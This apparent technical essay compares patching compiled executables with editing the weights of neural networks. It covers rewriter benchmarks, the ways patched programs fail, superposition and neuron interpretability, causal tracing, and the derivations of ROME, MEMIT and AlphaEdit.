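Other tools can work even when it is uncertain what the original instructions are. *Zipr* (Hiser, Nguyen-Tuong and Davidson, 2023) describes a tool that puts trampolines only at addresses a computed jump might reach and arranges the other code around them. When its disassemblers produce different readings of the same bytes, the tool includes both in the new program. Only the correct reading runs, so the other does nothing but take up space.

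Multiverse goes further and decodes instructions from every possible starting byte. Many newer programs make this unnecessary by marking the valid targets of computed jumps with an instruction called `endbr64`. Zhao, Yang and colleagues modified Multiverse to use these markers, which made adding code up to 1.3 times faster (*Exploiting Control-flow Enforcement Technology for Sound and Precise Static Binary Disassembly*, 2025).

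### Ten rewriters on 3,344 executables

Schulte, Brown and Folts (2022) ran the broadest test of these tools in *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of x86-64 Binary Rewriters*. They compiled 34 real programs and a trivial one with different compilers and settings, which gave 3,344 Linux executables. They then tested whether ten rewriters could process each executable without changing its behaviour, and whether the rewriters could add code that reports to AFL++, a tool that looks for bugs by running a program on many generated inputs.

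After the first task, a program passed if it could still perform a simple action such as printing its help text. After the second, it had to run correctly under AFL++.

| Rewriter | Works after unchanged rewrite | Works with added code |
|---|---|---|
| Zipr | 3,344 (100%) | 1,609 (48%) |
| ddisasm | 2,873 (86%) | 2,346 (70%) |
| E9Patch | 2,620 (78%) | 1,212 (36%) |
| reopt | 1,134 (34%) | 0 |
| Egalito | 983 (29%) | 0 |
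| rev.ng | 786 (24%) | 0 |
| Multiverse | 362 (11%) | 0 |
| RetroWrite | 309 (9%) | 254 (8%) |
| Uroboros | 96 (3%) | 0 |
| mctoll | 30 (1%) | 30 (1%) |

Some of the zeros are weaker evidence against the tools than they seem, because Multiverse does not support AFL++ at all and Egalito needs a modified version of it. But the gap between the columns also reflects a real difficulty. If a tool mistakes an address for an ordinary number, the program may still work as long as nothing moves. Adding code moves things, so the address can become wrong and the program can fail. Hiser and colleagues cite the comparison as showing that only Zipr transformed every program successfully, but this is true only of the first task.

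Checking that a program prints its help text is also a weak test. Schulte and colleagues ran the full test suites of three server programs on up to 120 builds, and 116 passed before any rewriting. After E9Patch performed a rewrite intended to leave behavior unchanged, 116 still passed. This was an easy task for E9Patch because it leaves the original code in place. ddisasm's versions passed the help-text test on all 120 builds but the full suites on only 86, and all 30 builds of one server failed. reopt's versions passed the help-text test on 87 builds and the full suites on 8.

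The results probably overstate how well the best tools work, because the developers of ddisasm and Zipr saw some of the results and test programs during the study and had the resources to fix particular failures. Schulte and colleagues conclude that rewriting is practical in many cases but impossible in general, because executables vary too much. They recommend checking in advance whether a tool can handle a given file. They regard trampolines as very reliable for adding code, but poorly suited to changing or removing existing code.

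### How redirected programs fail

The best-documented failure is a jump into the middle of a patch. The blog post *Windows Dangerous Detours, Part 3* (2008) gives an example with a function that starts at 0x401031 with a two-byte instruction. A loop follows at 0x401033, beginning with a five-byte call. Detours needs five bytes, so it copies both instructions elsewhere and writes its jump over them:

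`E9 E7 FF FF FF` = `jmp 0x40101D`

The first pass through the loop works, but the jump at the end still goes to 0x401033, which is now the third byte of the new jump. The processor tries to execute `FF FF`, which is not a valid instruction, and the program crashes.

If the loop starts exactly at the patch site, the program keeps running, but the added code runs on every pass instead of once. *Windows Dangerous Detours, Part 2* (2008) shows this with a similar function. E9Patch keeps every original instruction address valid as a jump target, which prevents the crash but not the repetition. Meng and Liu point out that preventing the repetition requires changing the jump at the end of the loop, which in turn requires knowing the control flow.

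Kprobes is more cautious. Before it replaces a breakpoint with a jump, it checks that no jump in the function lands on any byte it will overwrite except the first. It also rejects any function that contains a computed jump. If either check fails, it keeps the slower breakpoint. The Detours posts describe these failures as rather unlikely in practice, and *Dangerous Detours, Wrap-Up* (2008) warns that the analysis needed to prevent them takes substantial work and carries its own risks.

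If a patcher mistakes a table of constants for code and writes a jump over it, the program will later read parts of the jump as numbers. Duck and colleagues' simple disassembler could not handle a mixture of code and data in Chrome, so they skipped the affected part and patched the remaining 97.5% of the code section. Intel's compiler also puts data among the instructions on Linux. In Schulte and colleagues' test, Zipr's success rate with added code was 53% on programs compiled with GCC and 24% on those compiled with Intel's compiler.

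A patch can also be correct but incomplete. To avoid the overhead of a call, a compiler may copy a function's instructions into the places that call it, which is known as inlining. Patching the function itself leaves these copies unchanged. Keniston and colleagues warn that GCC may inline functions automatically and that Kprobes does not search for the copies. A security fix could therefore pass a test that calls the function directly while the bug remains in the inlined copies.

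When several callers share a function, changing it to fix one caller can break the others. Suppose two parts of a program call a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, but one of those parts needs the larger. The patcher should leave the function unchanged and redirect the faulty call to code that returns the larger number.

Programs can also depend on the return addresses stored in memory. C++ programs sometimes use them to trace back through the chain of function calls when handling errors, and Go programs do the same when managing memory. If a rewriter moves the calls, these addresses no longer match the tables the program uses to interpret them. Meng and Liu's tool translates each address back to its original value before the program looks it up. Schulte and colleagues had to switch off one test of the database Redis because it looked for a particular function name in such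 a trace.

Finally, some programs read their own code, for example to compute a checksum that detects tampering, and refuse to run if the result has changed. Any patch inside the checked region will trigger this, even a harmless one. Duck and colleagues assume that a program patched with E9Patch neither reads nor rewrites the patched instructions, and that it does not depend on exact timing, which even a correct trampoline changes.

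### Four properties of a binary patch

The safety of a binary patch depends on four properties, which hold with some exceptions. The patch is at a known address, it takes effect only when execution reaches that address, all other bytes stay the same, and restoring the old bytes removes it exactly.

An address is valid only for identical copies of a file, because another build may have the instruction somewhere else. Finding the address also depends on correct disassembly. If the compiler inlined a faulty function, the fault is repeated at several addresses, and missing any of them leaves part of it in place.

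The check in the worked example executes only if a run reaches 0x401136. The patcher can narrow the effect further by adding a condition to the new code, as a gated edit does in a neural network. But a patch to data affects every part of the program that reads that data, and E9Patch's loader runs each time the program starts, even if execution never reaches a patch site. Anything the new code writes to memory can also affect code far from the site.

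Keeping all other bytes unchanged is easy when the replacement fits. A trampoline needs additional code and usually a change to the headers, and eviction alters instructions unrelated to the fault. Wenzl and colleagues note that a rewriter that translates the whole program may rearrange all of it to make a small change. Even unchanged bytes can take on a second function. In the RAR repair, the bytes `74 27 49` still belong to the original instructions but are now also part of two jumps, so a later patch to them could send the jumps to the wrong place. E9Patch records such bytes and does not change them again. It also patches from the highest address down, because each of its jumps depends only on bytes that come after it.

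Reversing a patch requires only the original bytes. When Detours modifies a file on disk, it stores a copy of the original header in the section it adds, so it can later restore the header and delete the section. Overlapping patches must be removed in the right order. Removing a hook from a running program is riskier, and *Windows Dangerous Detours, Part 4* (2008) rates this as a more severe problem than the crashes described in the earlier posts of the series. Restoring the original bytes also doesn't correct past output, so any wrong values that a faulty patch wrote to a database remain there.

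## Whether a trained network has parts that can be edited separately

Three of the four properties of a binary patch hold for weights almost automatically. Each weight has a known address in the file, an edit leaves all other bytes unchanged, and writing back the old values removes the edit exactly. The fourth property, that a patch takes effect only when execution reaches it, is harder to reproduce. Functions and branches divide a program into parts that run at different times. Although a checkpoint is organized into layers and matrices, nothing in the file separates the weights for French grammar from those for the capital of Peru. The network may still have learned such divisions, but researchers disagree about the extent.

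### Why every weight takes part in every token

In a dense MLP layer, the standard kind, the model computes every neuron's activation for every token. The SiLU activation function gives exactly zero only when its input is exactly zero, so almost every neuron adds at least a small multiple of its column to the residual stream. Editing a neuron's column therefore has some effect on almost every token. If the neuron's activation is small, the change may be too small to alter the answer, but the editor cannot rule out an effect by reading the file, as a programmer can for a branch that a run never takes.

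A few weights, which researchers at Apple named super weights, affect almost everything a model does. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, one super weight is an entry in an early down-projection matrix. This entry sets how much one neuron adds to one coordinate of the residual stream. Setting it to zero raises the model's perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing, so the damaged model is close to guessing. Executables have critical bytes too, such as the entry point in the header, but the file format documents what those bytes do, while a checkpoint's header has no such documentation for super weights.

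Training a correction to the row that contained the removed weight, with all weights outside that row fixed, recovered 93% of the lost performance. The correction was spread over dozens of entries in the row instead of restoring the missing one, so other neurons took over its function. Finding a weight whose removal breaks a behaviour therefore doesn't establish that only that weight can support the behaviour.

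Mixture-of-experts models come closer to having control flow. They replace the single MLP layer in a block with many smaller ones, the experts, and a small network called a router picks which few to run for each token. If no token in a text goes to an edited expert, the model processes the text exactly as before. A binary patch gives the same guarantee when a program doesn't reach the patched code.

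In a mixture-of-experts model, a long text rarely avoids the edited expert entirely. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and each token uses 8 of them, chosen evenly and independently. The chance that a 100-token text never uses a particular expert is (1 − 8/256)^100, or about 4%. Real routers don't choose evenly, so an expert for an unusual kind of token may stay idle for longer. Once a single token reaches the edited expert, attention can carry the change to later tokens, and the altered residual stream can send those tokens to different experts in later layers. Many of these models also have a shared expert that processes every token, and editing it is no more selective than editing a dense layer.

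### Features that share directions

Even an edit aimed at one direction in the residual stream can affect unrelated inputs. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, use "feature" for something a network represents, such as the topic of a sentence or the language of a word, and usually describe it as a direction in a layer's vector space. A space with 1,024 dimensions fits only 1,024 directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which works as long as few features are active at once.

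A two-dimensional example shows the consequence for editing. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

`A = (1, 0)`

`B = (−0.5, 0.87)`

`C = (−0.5, −0.87)`

Suppose an editor wants to add a vector v to the output whenever A is present. The rank-one edit v Aᵀ does this, but it also adds −0.5 v when the input is B, because the dot product of A and B is −0.5. No other edit avoids the problem, because three directions in a plane can't all be edited separately. These three add up to zero, so A = −(B + C), and any change to the matrix that has no effect on B and C has no effect on A either.

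An edit to one feature usually disturbs others less in larger spaces. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1024, or 0.03, so the edit acts on an unrelated feature at about 3% of its strength. But related features can overlap much more, and the small effects on thousands of other features can add up.

The best-known evidence for superposition was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that individual neurons were the wrong thing to study, and trained a second network, typically a sparse autoencoder, to turn a layer's activity into a longer list of cleaner features. On this view, an editor has to work with directions spread across many neurons, and the original checkpoint contains no list of these directions.

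### Searching for the layer that stores a fact

Whatever the right unit is, an editor still has to choose a layer. Causal tracing is the best-known method for finding where a model stores a fact, and researchers used it to pick the layers for ROME, a formula that writes one new fact into a down-projection. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the procedure and illustrate it with a prompt that asks for the city of the Space Needle:

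1. Run the model on the prompt and save the vectors at every token and layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the saved vector. The layers above then compute their results from it as usual.
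4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The result is a fraction:

`tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)`

If putting back one vector raised the probability to 0.46, the effect would be (0.46 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about half. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the information is. In practice, experimenters restore several neighbouring layers at a time, five by default in this study, so the map shows the location only approximately.

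Hase and colleagues then tested whether edits work best where tracing finds the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they used ROME to make the model give a false answer, testing nine layers and editing one at a time. They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

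At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works at nearly every layer tested. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. But success at so many layers also counts against the idea that an editor must find the right one. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits to layers 4–9 could still change them. A likely reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact stored in another. Similarly, a binary patcher can change a result just before the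 program prints it and leave the faulty calculation as it was.

Hase and colleagues also looked for a connection between tracing results and editing success in four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing results were related to success in the task most like tracing itself, in which the edit has to bring back the correct answer when the subject is noisy. Even in that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. They also point out that many earlier researchers had confirmed they had found the right place by editing it and seeing the behaviour change, but few had tested whether editing somewhere else would work just as well.

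Later studies have mostly confirmed that tracing is unreliable for locating a fact in a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris were traced to layers 16, 12 and 20. The location of the Space Needle was traced to layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with another. In these cases, tracing did not provide the fixed address that a patcher needs, because the layer changed with the wording.

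How well tracing predicts where editing works also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, and editing kept working in many layers where tracing found little. Three methods of locating facts agreed closely in both models, so the mismatch does not seem to come from causal tracing alone.

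*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives a more favourable answer, judging edits by how well they last. Some localisation methods find the components that turn a stored fact into an answer in the required format. Edits to those components failed when the question came in another format, or when further training repaired the old mechanism. Edits to the components that first look up the fact were more robust. So the location of an edit may matter little for producing a new answer but a good deal for removing the old one. Programs have the same problem when a faulty function has been inlined in several places, because patching one copy leaves the fault in the others.

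### One main job per neuron

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata published in October 2026, challenged the view that networks mix unrelated things together. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped write the paper that introduced the car example as evidence for superposition. The essay says that the field, including Cammarata, misread that evidence. The original circuit appeared to spread a car feature across dog neurons so that later layers could recover it, but no later neuron reads that combination.

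Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model in which early researchers found the messiest neurons, with design changes that help deep layers learn. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car, rather than neurons that each responded to unrelated things. This is strong evidence about one image model but weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to store.

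Cammarata gives a rougher estimate for those. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number, because it depends on how many weak activations to count and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

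Both details matter more to someone editing a network than to someone who only wants to interpret it. A neuron's two poles share one column of the down-projection, which the layer adds when the activation is positive and subtracts when it is negative. If an editor adds Δ to the column to change the positive pole's effect, the negative pole's effect changes in the opposite direction. The neuron's weak responses use the same column, so an edit meant for texts about the Titanic would slightly affect texts about steam engines.

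In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the weak responses contribute by switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations for each token in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, rose by only 2.9%. This makes the density of activations less discouraging, because most neurons have almost no influence on any given token. The strong responses were also fairly easy to describe. Using a written description of a neuron, another model could simulate its strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Such descriptions are useful but incomplete documentation for an editor.

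inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert similar tokens. This evidence limits the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. It does not contradict the claim about main jobs, since a prediction may need 286,000 neurons that each do one thing.

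*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, which examined what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In the paper's samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is entirely consistent, but an editor who changed its column to correct an answer about the Gospel would also affect answers about the program. For a column edit, the range of inputs that activate a neuron matters as much as the consistency of what it adds.

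Editing a neuron that has only one job should have few side effects, but it may not be enough to change the behaviour if other neurons share that job. The 2026 results mostly support the idea that individual neurons have one job, but count against the idea that each job is confined to one neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. For example, if twenty neurons each supplied a twentieth of the evidence for "Seattle", each could be understandable, but deleting one would leave 95% of the evidence in place.

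This helps explain why overriding a fact is easier than removing it. One strong addition can outweigh twenty small ones without changing them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it.

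### Networks that a model wrote

Some networks have clearly separate parts because someone designed them that way. Researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a small version of the game Breakout, instead of training it. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, compared with 517 in the original.

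Astra's network has only 815 nonzero weights and uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track the ball's direction, and the other four predict where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle there. Its weights are in the hundreds, which makes its units behave like on/off switches. A network trained on the same game has almost no zero weights, and its typical weight is about 0.08.

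Goworek and colleagues gave two models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the written network along with the game's rules and source code, and asked each to translate the network into Python. Neither model could run the network, but both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. This is close to ordinary decompilation, and anyone who wanted to change the paddle's behavior could find the units responsible. The translation worked because the network had begun as a program. On handwritten digits, where no short set of rules does well, networks that Astra wrote averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design.

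*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) found the same pattern in 20 unpublished games. When language models could design their own networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Networks with the best model's designs, trained from scratch, solved only 1% of the test episodes, so gradient descent did not find these solutions even when the architecture allowed them.

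Written networks can also be fragile. In a second set of networks, with a fixed architecture, random changes the size of a single training step removed most of their success. Computing at lower precision changed the decisions of 11 of the 60 networks tested. Written networks also resemble executables in this way, since a small random change to an executable is likely to break something.

### How well Astra edited written and trained networks

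Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) compares the two kinds of network on a much wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks on small networks, with several versions of each. Astra received the weights and a description of the task. It could write programs to analyse the weights and run a network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. It had one attempt at each of 1,461 instances.

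Two of the ten kinds of task resemble patching. In a repair task, the goal is to restore a damaged network's original behaviour. An edit task requires changing the network's behaviour on some inputs while preserving it on all others, with a limit on which weights may change or on how complex the change may be.

| Task | Passed when the weights alone settle the answer | Passed when unseen data settle it | Passed overall |
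|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 59 of 59 | 25 of 79 (32%) | 84 of 138 (61%) |
| Edit | 15 of 15 | 23 of 43 (53%) | 38 of 58 (66%) |
| All ten kinds | 448 of 448 | 514 of 742 (69%) | 1,218 of 1,461 (83%) |

The bottom row's total counts 271 further instances in which the task description included a statistical model of the data or the fault. Astra passed 256 of them.

Of Astra's 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned in training. It passed all 478 instances with weights constructed by a program. In one edit task, Astra had to make a cat-and-dog classifier label pugs as cats through a simple change to one layer, without changing any other prediction. It failed on all four networks.

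Astra's failures on trained networks do not establish that the networks had no separate parts to edit, because most of those tasks also depended on photographs that Astra never saw. It often had to guess what inputs the network would receive. When the weights were learned, Astra failed 6% of the time if the answer did not depend on unseen data and 31% of the time if it did.

Many of the failures came from a wrong assumption that Astra did not check. One task was to rewrite the final layer of a dog and cat breed classifier so that pairs of similar breeds became single classes. The final layer has a row of weights for each breed, and multiplying that row by a photograph's features gives the breed's score. Astra gave each new class the average of its two breeds' rows, or something close to it, and failed on all ten networks.

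Averaging the rows can lower the correct class's score. Suppose the rows are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and a photograph of the first breed has the features (1, 0). The first breed's row scores 4, but the average row, (2, 2), scores 2, so a wrong class with a score of 3 would win. Taking the larger number at each position instead gives (4, 4), which scores 4. This rule passed on eight of the ten networks, which showed that the final layer could be edited and that Astra had chosen the wrong edit.

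The family of repair tasks with the most failures required Astra to undo the damage that further training on wrongly labelled photographs had done to a classifier. Astra failed 31 of the 43 instances. In all 43, it judged the size of the correction by eye and never ran the repaired network.

Astra's successor, Astra 6.2, has already improved on these results. On 30 instances chosen from tasks where Astra did worst, Astra passed 13 and Astra 6.2 passed 29. Of the 15 instances that depended on unseen photographs, Astra solved one and Astra 6.2 solved 14. The networks are small, but the trained ones evidently contain enough structure for a good editor to use. An editor can prove that a change to a constructed network is correct, but for most trained networks the proof would need facts about the inputs that the weights do not contain.

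### Training a network to have separate parts

Developers can create boundaries between parts during training instead of looking for them afterwards. Researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all weights had to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, were small enough to follow by hand. They were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predict text equally well. However, such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability. This rules out the method for large models at present, though it can produce small ones for study.

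Gradient routing is a less demanding method with a more limited result. The developer chooses in advance which weights certain training examples can change, and blocks their updates to all the others. If all examples about one subject update only the same group of neurons, deleting those neurons afterwards should remove most of what the model knows about that subject. The method doesn't constrain what the network learns within each group, so an editor gets a few large parts to work with rather than a readable circuit.

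Anthropic researchers tested a later version, selective gradient masking, by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved some neurons and attention heads for biology, let the biology articles update only those, and set them to zero after training. Relearning the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method for making a finished model forget. Training needed a few per cent more computation to reach the same general ability. The developer has to label the data and choose the subject before training starts, so the method can't help with a fault that nobody expected or a checkpoint that is already public.

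## Writing one fact into the weights and what else changes

Released checkpoints rarely have parts reserved for one subject, so correcting a single fact means changing a matrix that every token passes through. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, for example, ROME adds a matrix Δ to one layer's down-projection W. Researchers call this a closed-form edit because a formula gives Δ directly, without training the weights.

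### Deriving the edit

ROME treats the down-projection matrix W as a memory. Its input, a vector of activations, is the key k, and its output is the value v = Wk. In a layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a key has 3,584 numbers and a value has 1,024.

Suppose training has stored many such pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. If there are more pairs than neurons, W generally can't reproduce them all exactly. ROME assumes that training found the W with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖². The edited matrix must return a chosen value v* for a chosen key k*:

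`(W + Δ)k* = v*`

Many matrices Δ satisfy this equation, and ROME picks the one that adds the least error on the stored pairs. Since W already fits them as well as possible, the first-order effects of any change cancel, and the added error is exactly

`‖ΔK‖² = ‖Δk_1‖² + ‖Δk_2‖² + … = trace(Δ C Δᵀ), with C = KKᵀ`

The matrix C, which the paper calls the uncentered covariance of the keys, measures how strongly the stored keys point in each direction. Nobody has the full list of keys that training stored, so ROME estimates C by running the model on a sample of Wikipedia text.

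The rest is a standard minimization with a constraint. Let r = v* − Wk* be the gap between the wanted value and the current one, so that Δ must satisfy Δk* = r. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ, the minimum satisfies

`ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ`

Substituting this into Δk* = r gives Λ = r / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), and the edit is

`Δ = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)`

This is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so Δ has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of r. In a layer of the size above, 4,608 numbers are enough to describe the patch, but adding it changes nearly all of the matrix's 3.7 million weights.

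### Finding the key and the value

To find k*, ROME runs the model on texts that end with the subject's name and reads the neuron activations at the name's last token. The words before the name affect these activations, so ROME averages them over texts with different random openings. The choice of this token and a range of middle layers was based on causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues later found to be a poor guide to the best layer to edit.

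ROME finds v* by running gradient descent on the vector while the weights stay fixed. It searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when substituted for the layer's output at that token. A second term in the objective penalizes changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. The formula then turns k* and v* into a weight change.

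A binary patcher can look up the code for "greater than or equal" in Arm's manual. Someone editing model weights has to search for a vector for "located in Paris" because no manual lists one, and another search might end at a different vector that works equally well on the prompts used to find it.

### How much of the change another fact receives

The formula also gives the spillover. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by

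`Δk = r × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)`

The fraction is the share of the intended change that k receives. It equals 1 for k* itself.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with key k* = (1, 0) for the Space Needle and key k′ = (0.6, 0.8) for another tower. If C is the identity matrix I, the share for k′ is the dot product of the two keys, 0.6, so the other tower's output moves 60% as far towards Paris as the Space Needle's does.

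Now suppose that k′ is common in the stored text, so that C = I + 9k′k′ᵀ. The inverse is I − 0.9k′k′ᵀ, which gives

`C⁻¹k* = (1, 0) − 0.9 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.676, −0.432)`

`share of k′ = (0.676 × 0.6 − 0.432 × 0.8) / 0.676 = 0.06 / 0.676 ≈ 9%`

The edit still makes the full change to k*, but the direction it responds to now points away from k′. The covariance therefore protects common keys better than rare ones.

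A byte patch has no such partial effect, because a run that never reaches the patched address behaves exactly as before. With an edited matrix, a key's share is zero only if the key is exactly perpendicular to C⁻¹k*, and real activations almost never are. Whether the resulting change in output alters the model's answer depends on how far ahead its first choice was. The formula has no term that could work like a branch instruction, because doubling a key always doubles the change in its output.

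### Storing many facts with MEMIT

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. It puts all the new keys into a matrix K₁ and the gaps between their wanted and current values into a matrix R. Instead of requiring an exact result for each new key, it minimizes the sum of the errors on the old pairs and the new ones:

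`Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹`

C₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how much they count against the new ones. The update is a compromise between the two sets of keys. With C₀ = I and only the key k* = (1, 0) to add, MEMIT delivers half of the intended change to k* and 30% to k′, the same ratio as before.

MEMIT partly makes up for this by spreading each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first computes the vector the residual stream should contain after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current vector and that target, runs the model again because the keys in the layers above have changed, and edits layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains. The edit to layer 8 is meant to close all of the remaining gap.

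### Projecting the edit away from stored keys

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces this compromise with the stricter rule that an edit must have no effect on a sample of stored keys. The method computes the keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts, finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component, and builds a matrix P that keeps only those directions. An edit of the form ΔP then gives approximately zero for every key in the sample.

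If k′ is the only key to protect in the two-dimensional example, P = I − k′k′ᵀ. It turns k* into (0.64, −0.48), and the exact edit becomes r × (1, −0.75). This edit doesn't change the output for k′, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But it has to be 25% larger than the unprotected edit, because it can use only the part of k* perpendicular to k′. The required size rises steeply with the overlap between the keys. At an overlap of 0.99 instead of 0.6, the edit would have to be about seven times as large as the unprotected one.

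A larger edit can do more harm elsewhere. The last column below gives the share for a third key, (0, 1), which belongs to a fact that nobody thought to protect:

| Edit | Size | Share of k* | Share of k′ | Share of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = I | 1.00 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| C = I + 9k′k′ᵀ | 1.19 | 100% | 9% | −64% |
| Projected off k′ | 1.25 | 100% | 0% | −75% |

The first edit does not change the third fact, but both edits that protect k′ push it strongly in the opposite direction. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which gives edits more room to avoid such collisions, but the guarantee still covers only the keys in the sample.

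AlphaEdit's complete formula also protects the keys of earlier edits and penalizes large changes, so it reaches the new value only approximately. The projection is also approximate, because Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues of up to 0.01 as zero. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the sampled keys point in one direction, so some directions that P leaves open still contain a little stored knowledge.

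### The first results

In 2022, single edits scored very well on the tests of the time. The ROME paper introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". In its main test, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A second test repeats this with reworded prompts. A third uses similar subjects whose answers should not change, and measures how often the correct answer remains more probable than the new one.

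On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed the first test for 100% of 7,500 edits and the rewording test for 96.4%. The score on similar subjects fell from 78.1% to 75.4%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 40.4%. After the Curie edit, the model generated text saying that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, and it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with a fine-tuning method. They found ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

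MEMIT's main result, in 2022, was that editing could scale to thousands of facts. After it wrote 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions and to 89.7% of their rewordings. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, the model gave the new answer to 21.0% of the questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. With MEMIT, accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%. However, the ROME paper had pointed out that unrelated questions drawn from a large pool are a poor test for damage, since spillover is most likely to reach closely related subjects. The 26.6% is therefore weak evidence that MEMIT left other facts intact.

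### Facts that should change too

When one fact is edited, others often have to change with it. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France and leave it out of a list of Seattle landmarks. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. Programs can have a similar problem. A compiler that knows a circle's radius may calculate the area in advance and store both numbers, so patching the radius doesn't update the area.

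ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is because ROME attaches the new value to a key that the model produces when it processes the words "Space Needle", and a question that begins with Seattle doesn't produce that key.

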